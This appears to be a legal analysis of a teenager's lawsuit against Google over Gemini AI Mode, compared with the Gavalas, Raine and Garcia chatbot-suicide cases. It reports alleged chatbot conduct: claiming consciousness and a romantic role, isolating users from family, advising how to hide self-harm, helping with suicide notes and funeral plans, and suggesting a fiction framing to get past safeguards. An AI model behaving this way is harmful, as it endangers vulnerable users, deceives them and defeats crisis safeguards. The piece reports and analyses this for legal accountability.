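Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Florida, died on October 2, 2025, about two months after he began talking to Gemini. His father, Joel, sued Google and Alphabet in March 2026. He alleges that Gemini drew his son into a series of delusions and sent him to stage a "catastrophic accident" near Miami International Airport, as O'Brien (2026) reported for the Associated Press.

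Gemini called itself Jonathan's wife and addressed him as "my king", according to the summary of the complaint in AI Law Wiki's *Gavalas v Google LLC*. ABA Journal's *Google's AI platform incited man’s death by suicide and ‘mass casualty' attempt* reports that Gemini allegedly convinced him that it was a conscious superintelligence and that his father was a foreign intelligence asset. His father alleges that in Jonathan's last days, Gemini encouraged him to kill himself.

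A Google spokesperson said that Gemini had told Jonathan it was an AI and had referred him to a crisis hotline many times, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide*. The reminder that it was an AI may have done little good, because it would not have contradicted Jonathan's alleged belief that the AI was conscious.

The number of referrals is not public. According to AI Law Wiki, the complaint alleges that Google's systems flagged 38 "sensitive" queries about self-harm or violence on his account and that nobody intervened. This is consistent with Google's statement, since the same system could have raised the flags and displayed the hotline. But the wiki is unreliable. It calls this the first lawsuit to blame a chatbot for a user's death, although the families in the other two cases sued earlier.

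Google's reported legal arguments would apply even if Gemini had never shown Jonathan a hotline number. Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026) reports that Google asked the judge to dismiss the case in May 2026, arguing that a chatbot's changing outputs are not a suitable target for product-liability claims. In July it added that nobody can sue over a "hazard" found in words and ideas exchanged with a general-purpose AI. MLex's *Google files reply in support of dismissing US case* (2026) reports that Google also argued that the First Amendment protects the use of expressive tools like Gemini.

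No ruling on Google's request had become public by early December 2026. A ruling could matter a great deal to Emma's family. The Gavalas case is in the federal court for the Northern District of California, which also covers Santa Clara County, so Emma's case belongs there too unless a judge returns it to state court. The Gavalas ruling would not bind another trial judge, but any judge in Emma's case would read it closely because the defendants are the same and both families blame Gemini.

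### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in the autumn of 2024 and died by suicide the following April. His parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco on August 26, 2025. Their claims include wrongful death, product liability and negligence, according to *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (Watwe, 2025).

The messages in their complaint are the closest published parallel to what Emma's family alleges. ChatGPT advised Adam against confiding in his mother. When he wrote that he wanted to leave a sign so that someone would find it and try to stop him, ChatGPT urged him not to leave one. Near the end, it offered to help him draft a suicide note. OpenAI has responded that the complaint uses selected portions of the conversations that need more context.

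According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), OpenAI stated in a November 2025 court filing that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. His parents do not deny that it gave him hotline numbers. They allege that he got past the safeguards by saying he was writing fiction, and that ChatGPT had suggested this excuse.

The complaint also counts 1,275 mentions of suicide by ChatGPT, about six times as many as by Adam. Given OpenAI's figure of "more than 100" directions to seek help, that is roughly one for every 12 mentions. The comparison is crude because one reply can mention suicide several times and some mentions may be in the referrals themselves, but it suggests that OpenAI's figure is less impressive than it sounds.

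OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. In its filing, it points out that he told the chatbot he had had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it. That is a serious objection to any claim that ChatGPT made him suicidal, but a much weaker answer to the claim that ChatGPT made him worse. His disclosure of that history was also a reason for ChatGPT to reply more cautiously. OpenAI also argues that Adam broke its terms of use, which bar minors from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent and everyone from evading its safeguards.

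The case has since become part of a much larger proceeding. At the end of January 2026, a San Francisco judge ordered that a group of lawsuits against OpenAI be coordinated so that one judge could manage their shared questions. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) counts 12 cases, and Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counts 13. By December there were 33, all before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

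OpenAI argues in those cases that ChatGPT is a service rather than a product. If the judge agrees, the families could not rely on strict product liability, under which a company can be responsible for a defect even if it was not careless. By early December, no ruling or trial date in the case over Adam's death had become public. The litigation could last for years, according to *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026).

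### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died in February 2024 after about ten months on Character.AI. That October, his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, its two founders and Google. She alleged that a chatbot had pulled him into an emotionally and sexually abusive relationship, the Associated Press reported. Google had not made the chatbot, but Garcia's lawyers alleged that it gave Character.AI significant assistance and knew about the dangers, according to the Tech Justice Law Project, which represented her.

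The chatbot was playing a character from *Game of Thrones*. In their last exchange, Sewell wrote about coming home to it, and it urged him to do so. Neither message mentions death, but according to the complaint, he had told the chatbot earlier that he was thinking about suicide.

Sewell probably never saw a crisis referral. In October 2024, eight months after his death, Character.AI announced that it had recently added a pop-up that directs users to a hotline when they mention self-harm. Garcia (2025) told a Senate committee that the company had marketed the app as safe for children 12 and over.

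Character.AI argued that the First Amendment barred her claims. It was the first company to ask a court to dismiss one of the chatbot lawsuits, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*. Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025) reports that in May 2025 Judge Anne Conway dismissed a claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress, but let most of the case proceed, including the wrongful-death claim. The product-liability claims against Google also survived, according to Dupré's *Judge Slaps Down Attempt to Throw Out Lawsuit*.

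Conway wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" that a chatbot's output is speech. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, by the free-speech group FIRE, calls her analysis cursory and argues that the First Amendment has barred similar claims against other media for decades. Courts have rejected lawsuits that blamed songs and films for suicides. But a song has the same words for every listener, while a chatbot writes a new reply to one person, who may have just said that he wants to die. Courts could reasonably treat the two differently, and Conway left the question open for later in the case.

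In January 2026, Google and Character.AI agreed in principle to settle with Garcia and several other families, and their filings contained no admission of liability, according to Fortune (2026). Companies settle both strong and weak cases to save money or keep internal documents out of court, so the settlement is poor evidence about what caused Sewell's death.

### How Emma's case compares

Emma's case most resembles Adam's. Both teenagers started using a general-purpose chatbot for schoolwork and came to confide in it. Emma's family says her heavy use lasted at most three and a half months before the crisis, longer than Jonathan's two months but much shorter than the time Adam or Sewell spent with a chatbot.

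The allegations about Adam, Jonathan and Emma all involve secrecy. ChatGPT discouraged Adam from talking to his mother, and Gemini allegedly turned Jonathan against his father. Emma's family alleges that the chatbot advised her on how to keep her parents, siblings and friends from noticing. In each case, the chatbot would have made it less likely that someone close to the user could step in.

The alleged help with planning is also similar. ChatGPT offered to work on Adam's note, and Gemini allegedly suggested songs and quotations for Emma's funeral. Another of the San Francisco cases concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon. According to The San Francisco Focal, he allegedly told ChatGPT in April 2026 that he wanted to schedule social media posts to appear after his death, and ChatGPT allegedly helped him. If these accounts are accurate, the chatbots responded to signs of immediate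 danger as if they were ordinary writing or scheduling tasks. The allegation about Emma's funeral document is more believable because a rival's chatbot appears to have failed in the same way.

The biggest difference is that Emma survived. Unlike the other three, she can explain what she read, how she understood it and what else was happening in her life. But the injury her family has to show is a psychiatric crisis, which is harder to date and measure than a death, and its causes may be just as hard to separate.

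Emma also used a search feature, while Sewell used an app built around relationships with characters. No public account of her case describes AI Mode taking on a persona or professing love, as Gemini allegedly did with Jonathan. Google can therefore argue more convincingly that it did not design AI Mode as a companion. That may matter under California's companion-chatbot law, but it would not make AI Mode safe. ChatGPT was not playing a lover when it wrote to Adam, and a 13-year-old may be more likely to believe a diagnosis from a search engine than one from a fictional character.

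Emma's case differs from all three because of the laptop. Sewell's parents had taken his phone away shortly before he died, though he found it again. Emma's parents could hardly have confiscated a Chromebook that she needed for school, even if they had known about the chatbot. Google would also find it awkward to copy OpenAI's argument about terms of use. If Google's settings allowed 13-year-olds with school accounts to use AI Mode, as seems likely, Emma had permission to use it.

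### Lawsuits as evidence

A single lawsuit can show that a failure is possible if the messages are authentic. OpenAI's complaint that the excerpts were selective mainly disputes context and cause, so there is little doubt that ChatGPT wrote at least some very bad replies to a suicidal teenager. Adam's case also shows that a chatbot can refer a user to help many times and still write such replies. This fits the most likely reading of the public statements about Emma, that Gemini both referred her to help and wrote things it should not have.

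The cases also suggest how Google will defend itself. Google and OpenAI have both cited crisis referrals and argued against treating a chatbot as a product. Google and Character.AI have both invoked the First Amendment. Google will probably use all of these arguments against Emma's family if the facts allow. It would find it harder to reuse OpenAI's argument about Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts, because Emma's family says she had no history of mental illness. Google would need evidence from before December 2025 to challenge that.

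Lawsuits cannot show how common the harm is, because a case reaches court only if someone came to harm, the family found the conversations and a lawyer thought the claim worth bringing. Conversations in which a chatbot persuaded a teenager to wake her mother do not lead to lawsuits. The complaints could look much the same whether chatbots seriously harm one user in ten thousand or one in ten million.

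The same selection makes crisis referrals look less useful than they may be. Adam received many referrals before he died, and Google says Jonathan did too. People who called the hotline and recovered have no reason to appear in these lawsuits, so the cases cannot show what share of referrals work.

In July, lawyers told the San Francisco judge that the number of suits against OpenAI could soon double to 50 or more, according to Swift. The growing number of cases does not prove that chatbots are becoming more dangerous, because more people were using them by then, and publicity about the early cases had prompted other families to look through old conversations and call a lawyer.

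About 14 in every 100,000 Americans die by suicide each year. At that rate, about 7,000 of every 50 million chatbot users would die by suicide each year even if chatbots had no effect, and some of them would have discussed their plans with a chatbot. A few dozen lawsuits are therefore consistent with chatbots causing very few deaths, preventing more than they cause, or causing far more than have led to lawsuits.

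Some of the cases also share lawyers, so they are not fully independent. The law firm Edelson represents both the Raine and Gavalas families. The Tech Justice Law Project has worked for Garcia, the Raines and Mathias's father, and it joined Emma's lawyers in the December 1 class action over AI in schools. When the same lawyers describe several chatbots in similar terms, some of the similarity comes from the lawyers. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes an extreme example, in which eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI separately on the same day, with the same outside counsel and long identical passages in their complaints.

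Similar chatbot replies in Adam's and Jonathan's chat records are stronger evidence than similar accusations in their families' complaints, because the records are more independent of each other. Adam and Jonathan used different companies' products on opposite sides of the country, and no lawyer was involved when the chatbots replied.

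## What the family must prove and which records could prove it

Emma's lawyers must show that each part of a claim is more likely true than not, a much lower standard than proof beyond reasonable doubt. They make eight claims, according to Bot Mutiny, and one successful claim could be enough to win damages.

A judge may first have to decide which state's law applies to most of the family's claims. The family sued in California, but Emma lived and became ill in North Carolina. California courts use their own law unless a party persuades them that another state has more at stake. North Carolina does not allow strict liability in product cases, so the family would lose two claims if that state's law applied. The negligence claims could continue under either state's law. Google has not publicly raised this issue.

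### Defective design and failure to warn

Two of the claims are for strict liability, which would spare the family from having to show that Google was careless.

Under California law, a jury can find a design defective if the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Or the family can show that the design was a substantial factor in causing the harm, and Google then has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The second route would help the family considerably, because Google holds most of the evidence about those risks.

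If the alleged defect is how Gemini replies to a suicidal child, the conversation logs are the main evidence. If it is the lack of enforced breaks, alerts to adults or an off switch for schools, Google's design documents matter more. The family could win over those missing features even if Gemini's replies were milder than the lawyers suggest, as long as their absence contributed to Emma's crisis.

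The family may not be able to use Google's later improvements as evidence. In April 2026, the month after the crisis, Google updated Gemini's mental-health safeguards. It also announced that it had trained Gemini to avoid acting as a human-like companion, according to CTV News' *Google adds Gemini crisis features amid lawsuit over user's suicide*. Federal courts generally do not let a plaintiff use later fixes to prove a defect, but California's state courts do in strict-liability cases. Both allow such evidence to show that a safer design was possible, if the company disputes that. The move to federal court could therefore affect whether a jury hears about these changes.

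To prove the strict-liability claim about warnings, the family must show that the danger was known or knowable when Google supplied the product, that ordinary users would not have recognized it, that Google did not warn them adequately, and that the lack of an adequate warning contributed to the harm. The useful records are Google's notices to schools, any consent form Emma's parents signed, and whatever AI Mode displayed on her screen, though a line stating that AI can make mistakes would be a poor warning about suicide.

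The school's decision to block the Gemini app and ChatGPT is good evidence that it would have acted on a warning. Google could partly rebut this by showing that staff already knew Search contained a similar chatbot. But staff could have known about the chatbot without knowing that it might help a child hide self-harm.

### Negligence and emotional distress

The three negligence claims concern careless design, failure to warn, and carelessness in general. For each, the family must show that Google owed Emma a duty of care, that it failed to act as a reasonable company would have, and that this failure caused her injury.

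Google would find it hard to argue that nobody could have foreseen the danger. When it released Gemini 3 Flash, it had been a defendant for 14 months in Megan Garcia's lawsuit over her son's suicide. Seven months before the release, the advocacy groups EPIC and Fairplay had also warned the Federal Trade Commission, in their *Letter to FTC re Google Gemini* (2025), that AI chatbots posed "heightened risks" to young children. They argued that Google needed parents' consent under the federal privacy law for children under 13. The letter is evidence of a general warning, but it could not have been about Gemini 3 Flash, which Google had not yet released.

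Google's safety tests would show how carefully it acted. Negligence law does not require a perfect product, so thorough testing and quick repairs would help Google even if a few replies were terrible. After the Gavalas lawsuit, Google publicly acknowledged that its models were "not perfect" in difficult conversations, according to Engadget's *Google updates Gemini's mental health safeguards*, but that admission is too general to establish carelessness. A list of known, unfixed failures with suicidal teenagers would be much stronger evidence.

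The claim that Google should have alerted an adult may be hard to win because American courts are generally reluctant to hold people liable for failing to rescue someone. In 1988, California's Supreme Court ruled that church counselors had no legal duty to refer a suicidal young man to a psychiatrist. The family can reply that Emma was a child on a school account, and that Gemini allegedly made her danger worse rather than just failing to remove it. The second argument is stronger, but it depends on what Gemini wrote.

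California treats negligent infliction of emotional distress as a form of negligence. Emma would have to show distress so serious that an ordinary person could not cope with it. Records of her emergency evaluation and weekly therapy could fairly easily show that her distress was this serious, but not what caused it. The EdTech Law Center describes the claims as Emma's, so her mother's distress at watching the suicide note appear is probably not part of the case.

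### Fraudulent concealment

To prove fraudulent concealment, the family must show that Google deliberately hid an important fact it had a duty to disclose. They must also show that they did not know the fact, would have acted differently if they had known it, and suffered harm as a result. This claim is harder to prove than negligence because the family must prove intent to deceive.

Proving that Google had a duty to disclose is another difficulty. That duty usually depends on some dealing between the two sides, but Emma's parents dealt mainly with her school. A misleading half-truth can also create the duty. In 2025, Google told schools that features like Gemini were off by default for teenagers. If AI Mode was on by default for Emma, her lawyers could argue that this statement was a misleading half-truth. Google might have a good answer if the statement clearly concerned only the Gemini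 app.

The best evidence would be an internal warning about the danger to teenagers, dated shortly before Google told schools the same product was safe. If Google believed, even mistakenly, that AI Mode was safe, that would badly weaken this claim but would not affect the negligence claims.

### California's companion chatbot law

The eighth claim is based on California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), which begins at section 22601 of the state's Business and Professions Code. It defines a companion chatbot as an AI system with a natural-language interface that gives "adaptive, human-like responses" and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by having human-like features and being able to sustain a relationship across multiple interactions.

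The definition excludes bots used only for customer service, business operations, technical assistance, internal research, or productivity and analysis related to source information. It also excludes video-game bots that can discuss only the game, and stand-alone voice assistants that neither sustain a relationship nor tend to provoke an emotional response.

An operator may not let a companion chatbot engage with users unless the operator maintains a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content. The protocol must include a crisis referral when a user expresses suicidal thoughts, and the operator must publish details of the protocol online. Archived copies of Google's website could show whether Google published these details for AI Mode in early 2026.

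The law requires a protocol "for preventing" harmful content. How often that protocol can fail is arguable, but one bad reply would probably not prove a violation. The duty to refer users is more specific. If Emma plainly told Gemini she was suicidal and no hotline appeared, the family would have a good argument that Google broke the law, regardless of its internal policy.

Other duties apply when the operator "knows" that a user is a minor. The operator must tell the child that she is talking to an AI, and must repeat this every three hours along with a reminder to take a break. It must also take reasonable measures against certain sexual content, which is not at issue in the public accounts of Emma's case. Google's rules treat school accounts as belonging to minors by default, which is strong evidence that it knew Emma's age group. Timestamps would show whether she ever used AI Mode for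 three hours without a substantial gap, though the law does not specify how long a gap must be to end an interaction.

Anyone injured by a violation can sue for a court order, legal fees, and either actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The law does not specify how to count violations. If each missed referral counts separately, 200 of them would be worth $200,000, but operating without a protocol might count as one violation. The count would matter less if Emma's actual damages were large.

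The law took effect on January 1, 2026, after Emma's heavy use began. Conversations in December cannot have violated it, but it was in force for the 76 days from January 1 to March 17, which include the "Funeral" document and the busiest month of messages. The family would still have to separate the harm done in that period from anything that had already happened. Governor Gavin Newsom signed further laws in September 2026, including limits on chatbot sessions (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*), but these came too late to apply to Emma's conversations.

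Emma's home state may be a bigger problem than the date. The law defines an operator as someone who makes a companion chatbot platform available to "a user in the state". Google offers AI Mode to Californians, so it could be an operator, and the duty about suicide refers to "users" without limiting them to the state. But California courts presume that the state's laws do not cover events elsewhere unless lawmakers clearly intended them to. The family could answer that Google designed and ran AI Mode from California. A court could reasonably decide this either way.

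### Whether AI Mode is a companion chatbot

The family has a reasonable argument because the text covers systems based on what they can do. AI Mode can discuss loneliness, family trouble and despair in human-like language, and Emma allegedly had such conversations with it for months. The exclusion for research and productivity applies only to bots used solely for those purposes, and Emma used AI Mode for much more than schoolwork.

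The exclusions also suggest that the definition is broad, since lawmakers would have had little reason to exclude customer-service bots if it covered only artificial friends and lovers. Before Newsom signed the bill, the law firm Crowell & Moring warned in *New Calif. Chatbot Bill May Make AI Assistants Into Liabilities* that it might cover website chatbots and virtual assistants. *California Companion Chatbot Bill*, by the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims, treats bots built for practical tasks as generally exempt, but notes that if a bot falls outside the listed exemptions, its purpose does not decide whether the law covers it.

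On the other hand, most people would not call a search engine a companion. If the definition covered any chatbot able to hold a personal conversation, it would cover nearly all of them, and the word "companion" would add little. AI Mode also tended to turn down affection in Common Sense Media's tests, which fits poorly with a product meant to meet social needs, although the law does not require that purpose.

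Lawmakers were worried about artificial friends and partners. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 300 (Padilla)* (2026), a January 2026 analysis of a follow-up bill, concentrates on them but also discusses Adam Raine's use of ChatGPT, a general-purpose chatbot. That discussion gives the family some support, but it is weak evidence of what lawmakers meant in 2025 because the committee's staff wrote it after the original law passed.

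An Assembly committee's analysis of *AB 1988*, another 2026 California bill, includes a recommendation to adopt New York's definition, which covers systems *designed* to simulate a sustained human relationship. That would be a much harder test for Emma's family to meet. The recommendation suggests that people working on the law saw a problem with California's wording, but it does not establish which products that wording covers.

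The weakest part of the family's case is the claim that AI Mode could sustain a relationship "across multiple interactions". The claim is fairly strong if AI Mode remembered Emma from one conversation to the next, but if each conversation started from nothing, the relationship existed mostly in Emma's mind. The family's complaint about missing student transcripts could hurt this claim, because a student who cannot reopen old conversations may have to start again each time. Google's records of what the model received with each message would settle whether it had information from earlier conversations.

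The law's wording slightly favors the family, but a judge who considers the law's purpose could still decide that it doesn't cover AI Mode. Starting on July 1, 2027, operators must report how many crisis referrals they issued in the previous calendar year, so the first reports should cover 2026. Whether Google includes AI Mode in its report would suggest how the company reads the law.

The family's negligence and product claims could succeed even if the law does not cover AI Mode, because the law adds to other legal duties rather than replacing them.

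### Speech, products and platform immunity

Google had not publicly set out its legal defense to Emma's claims by early December 2026. Its arguments about product liability and the First Amendment in the Gavalas case are the best guide to what it might argue here.

There is good precedent for arguing that a chatbot's words are not a product. In 1991, the federal appeals court that covers California ruled against two people who needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia. It held that product liability does not apply to the ideas in a book. But the judges suggested that software might be a product if it failed to do what its makers designed it to do. Gemini is software that produces words, so it has features of both.

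Judge Anne Conway made a similar distinction in the Garcia case in May 2025. She let the product claims proceed where they concerned defects in the Character.AI app, rather than ideas or expression within it. If a judge in Emma's case follows her, claims about missing breaks or failed age settings would be more likely to proceed than a claim that Gemini's words were the defect. The family could still use those words as evidence that a safety filter had failed. Conway sits in Florida, so her decision does not bind California courts.

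Another possible defense is Section 230, a federal law that generally prevents courts from treating a website as the publisher of information that someone else provided. It would probably protect Google if Emma's only complaint were that Search had linked to a harmful forum. The law is a poor fit for Gemini's own replies, because Google's system composed them. Advice on hiding self-harm from a particular girl's family goes well beyond rearranging what other people have written, though a defendant could argue that this is all a chatbot does. Google has not publicly raised Section 230 against Emma's family.

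A July 2026 ruling in a privacy case, Thele v. Google, shows why the lawyers need evidence about Emma's own conversations. The plaintiffs complained that Google had enabled Gemini by default in Gmail and other services, where it "could have" gathered sensitive information. The federal court in Northern California ruled that this injury was not concrete enough because the plaintiffs had to allege what the AI actually did, Inside Class Actions reports. Emma's family alleges particular replies and a psychiatric crisis, so their case should pass that test. An argument based mainly on safety benchmarks would be closer to the one that failed in Thele.

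### Causation and shared fault

The family must show that Google's product or conduct was a substantial factor in Emma's injury, but not that it was the only cause. Google could still be responsible for making her worse if she was already vulnerable in December, because a person's vulnerability generally does not excuse a company that harms them.

If the logs show that Emma described ordinary sadness and Gemini introduced the idea of a severe disorder, which she then repeated for weeks, Gemini's influence would be fairly clear. If she already firmly believed she had such a disorder and had a suicide plan when the conversations began, the family would have to argue that Gemini prolonged or worsened her crisis.

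A California jury could also assign part of the fault to a school or software company that is not a defendant. Google would then owe only its own share of the damages for emotional suffering. The misdirected alert reached Emma's parents on March 17, so that mistake may have caused little harm. If there was an earlier alert that nobody read, it would matter much more.

Emma's own choices are a weak basis for reducing Google's liability. Courts judge a child's care for her own safety by what is reasonable for a child of her age, and Emma was 13 and allegedly too ill to protect herself.

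### What Google's executives knew

The complaint alleges that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and its co-founder Sergey Brin ordered staff to put Gemini throughout the company's products, and that Google released Gemini 3 Flash months ahead of schedule. According to the lawyers, top executives knew the model was dangerous but released it anyway to gain ground on OpenAI and Anthropic. Neither the press release nor Bot Mutiny's summary identifies a document or witness that supports the claim that executives knew of the danger.

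The KORA tests almost certainly cannot show what Pichai or Brin knew, because OpenAI released GPT-5.2, the model that graded them, only six days before Google released Gemini 3 Flash. The results might still support the negligence claims by showing that Google *should* have run similar tests and discovered a problem.

The schedule should be fairly easy to check from internal plans. An earlier release date would matter if Google had cancelled or shortened safety tests to meet it. The date alone is not damning, since companies often move quickly when a rival does.

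To prove knowledge, the family would need Google's pre-release test results, especially for teenagers in distress, and evidence of who saw them. An email warning Pichai that the new model handled suicidal teenagers worse than the old one would be very strong evidence. A slide with an average safety score would be much weaker evidence, because the average could hide that problem. If Google had run no such tests, the family would have a stronger claim of carelessness but a weaker claim of knowledge.

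What the executives knew could also affect punitive damages, if the family seeks them. California requires clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud. For a corporation, an officer, director or managing agent must have been involved in the conduct or approved it.

For now, the allegation of a rushed release is plausible, but no public evidence supports the allegation of knowledge. This is unsurprising, because plaintiffs usually cannot demand a company's internal documents until after they sue.

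### Access to Emma's conversations

The EdTech Law Center alleges that Google suppresses AI transcripts on student accounts but not on personal ones. Google might have a legitimate reason for the difference, such as storing less information about children.

Emma's parents had few legal ways to obtain the chats before suing. The federal law on children's online privacy lets parents review data collected from children under 13, but she was 13. Another federal law, FERPA, lets parents inspect education records held by a school or by someone acting for it. Google classifies Search as outside its core school package, so the company might not count as acting for the school when it stores a student's AI conversations.

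The lawyers quote Emma's messages and estimate her monthly total, so they have at least some of the messages, but no public account explains how they obtained them. Her mother logged into the school account on March 17. Reports say she found the suicide note in Google Docs, but they don't describe her finding the AI conversations.

One possible source is the laptop's browser history. The web address of a Google search normally contains the words the user typed, so the history could preserve some of Emma's questions without any of Gemini's replies. That would fit the press release, which quotes only Emma. But the lawyers also describe detailed advice about a eulogy and songs, which suggests they have some replies, perhaps from screenshots, text Emma copied, or a partial data export. They emphasize "fully intact, formatted transcripts" for other users, which may mean the material they received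 was incomplete or hard to read.

Google must preserve relevant records once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit. More than seven months passed between Emma's crisis and the filing, and the date her lawyers first contacted the company is not public. If Google routinely deletes student conversations after a few months, it may have deleted some of the most important evidence before anyone had a duty to keep it.

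### The decisive records

| Record | Who probably holds it | What it could settle |
|---|---|---|
| Full conversation logs with timestamps | Google | What Gemini wrote, who raised each subject first, and how long sessions lasted |
| Logs of crisis panels | Google | Whether and when a hotline appeared on Emma's screen |
| Safety tests and release records | Google | What staff and executives knew, and when |
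| Account settings and their history | The school and Google | Whether Google treated Emma as a minor, and who allowed AI Mode |
| Medical and counseling records | Her doctors and the school | When her symptoms began, and what clinicians thought had caused them |

The family needs conversation logs that show which model wrote each reply. Google may have switched AI Mode to Gemini 3 Flash partway through Emma's use, or used different models for different questions. If an older model wrote the worst replies, the allegations about a rushed release would matter much less, though Google could still be liable for AI Mode.

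The logs should also include the instructions Google gave the model and any filters it applied. Typing Emma's messages into today's AI Mode would be a poor substitute for these records.

A history of changes to the school's settings would be more useful than the current settings. It could show whether someone mislabeled Emma as an adult and whether the school could ever have blocked AI Mode without blocking Search. The monitoring company's logs could show whether its software detected earlier signs of danger and where it sent any alerts.

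Suing over a psychiatric injury gives Google a strong argument for seeing Emma's treatment records, although a judge can limit their use and keep them out of public view. Records from before December 2025 could support her family's statement that she had no history of mental illness, or give Google its best evidence against it. Clinicians' notes from March 17 would be especially valuable because they predate the lawsuit. If Emma told the doctors about the AI that night, before she had met any lawyer, a jury would have good reason to believe it mattered to her.
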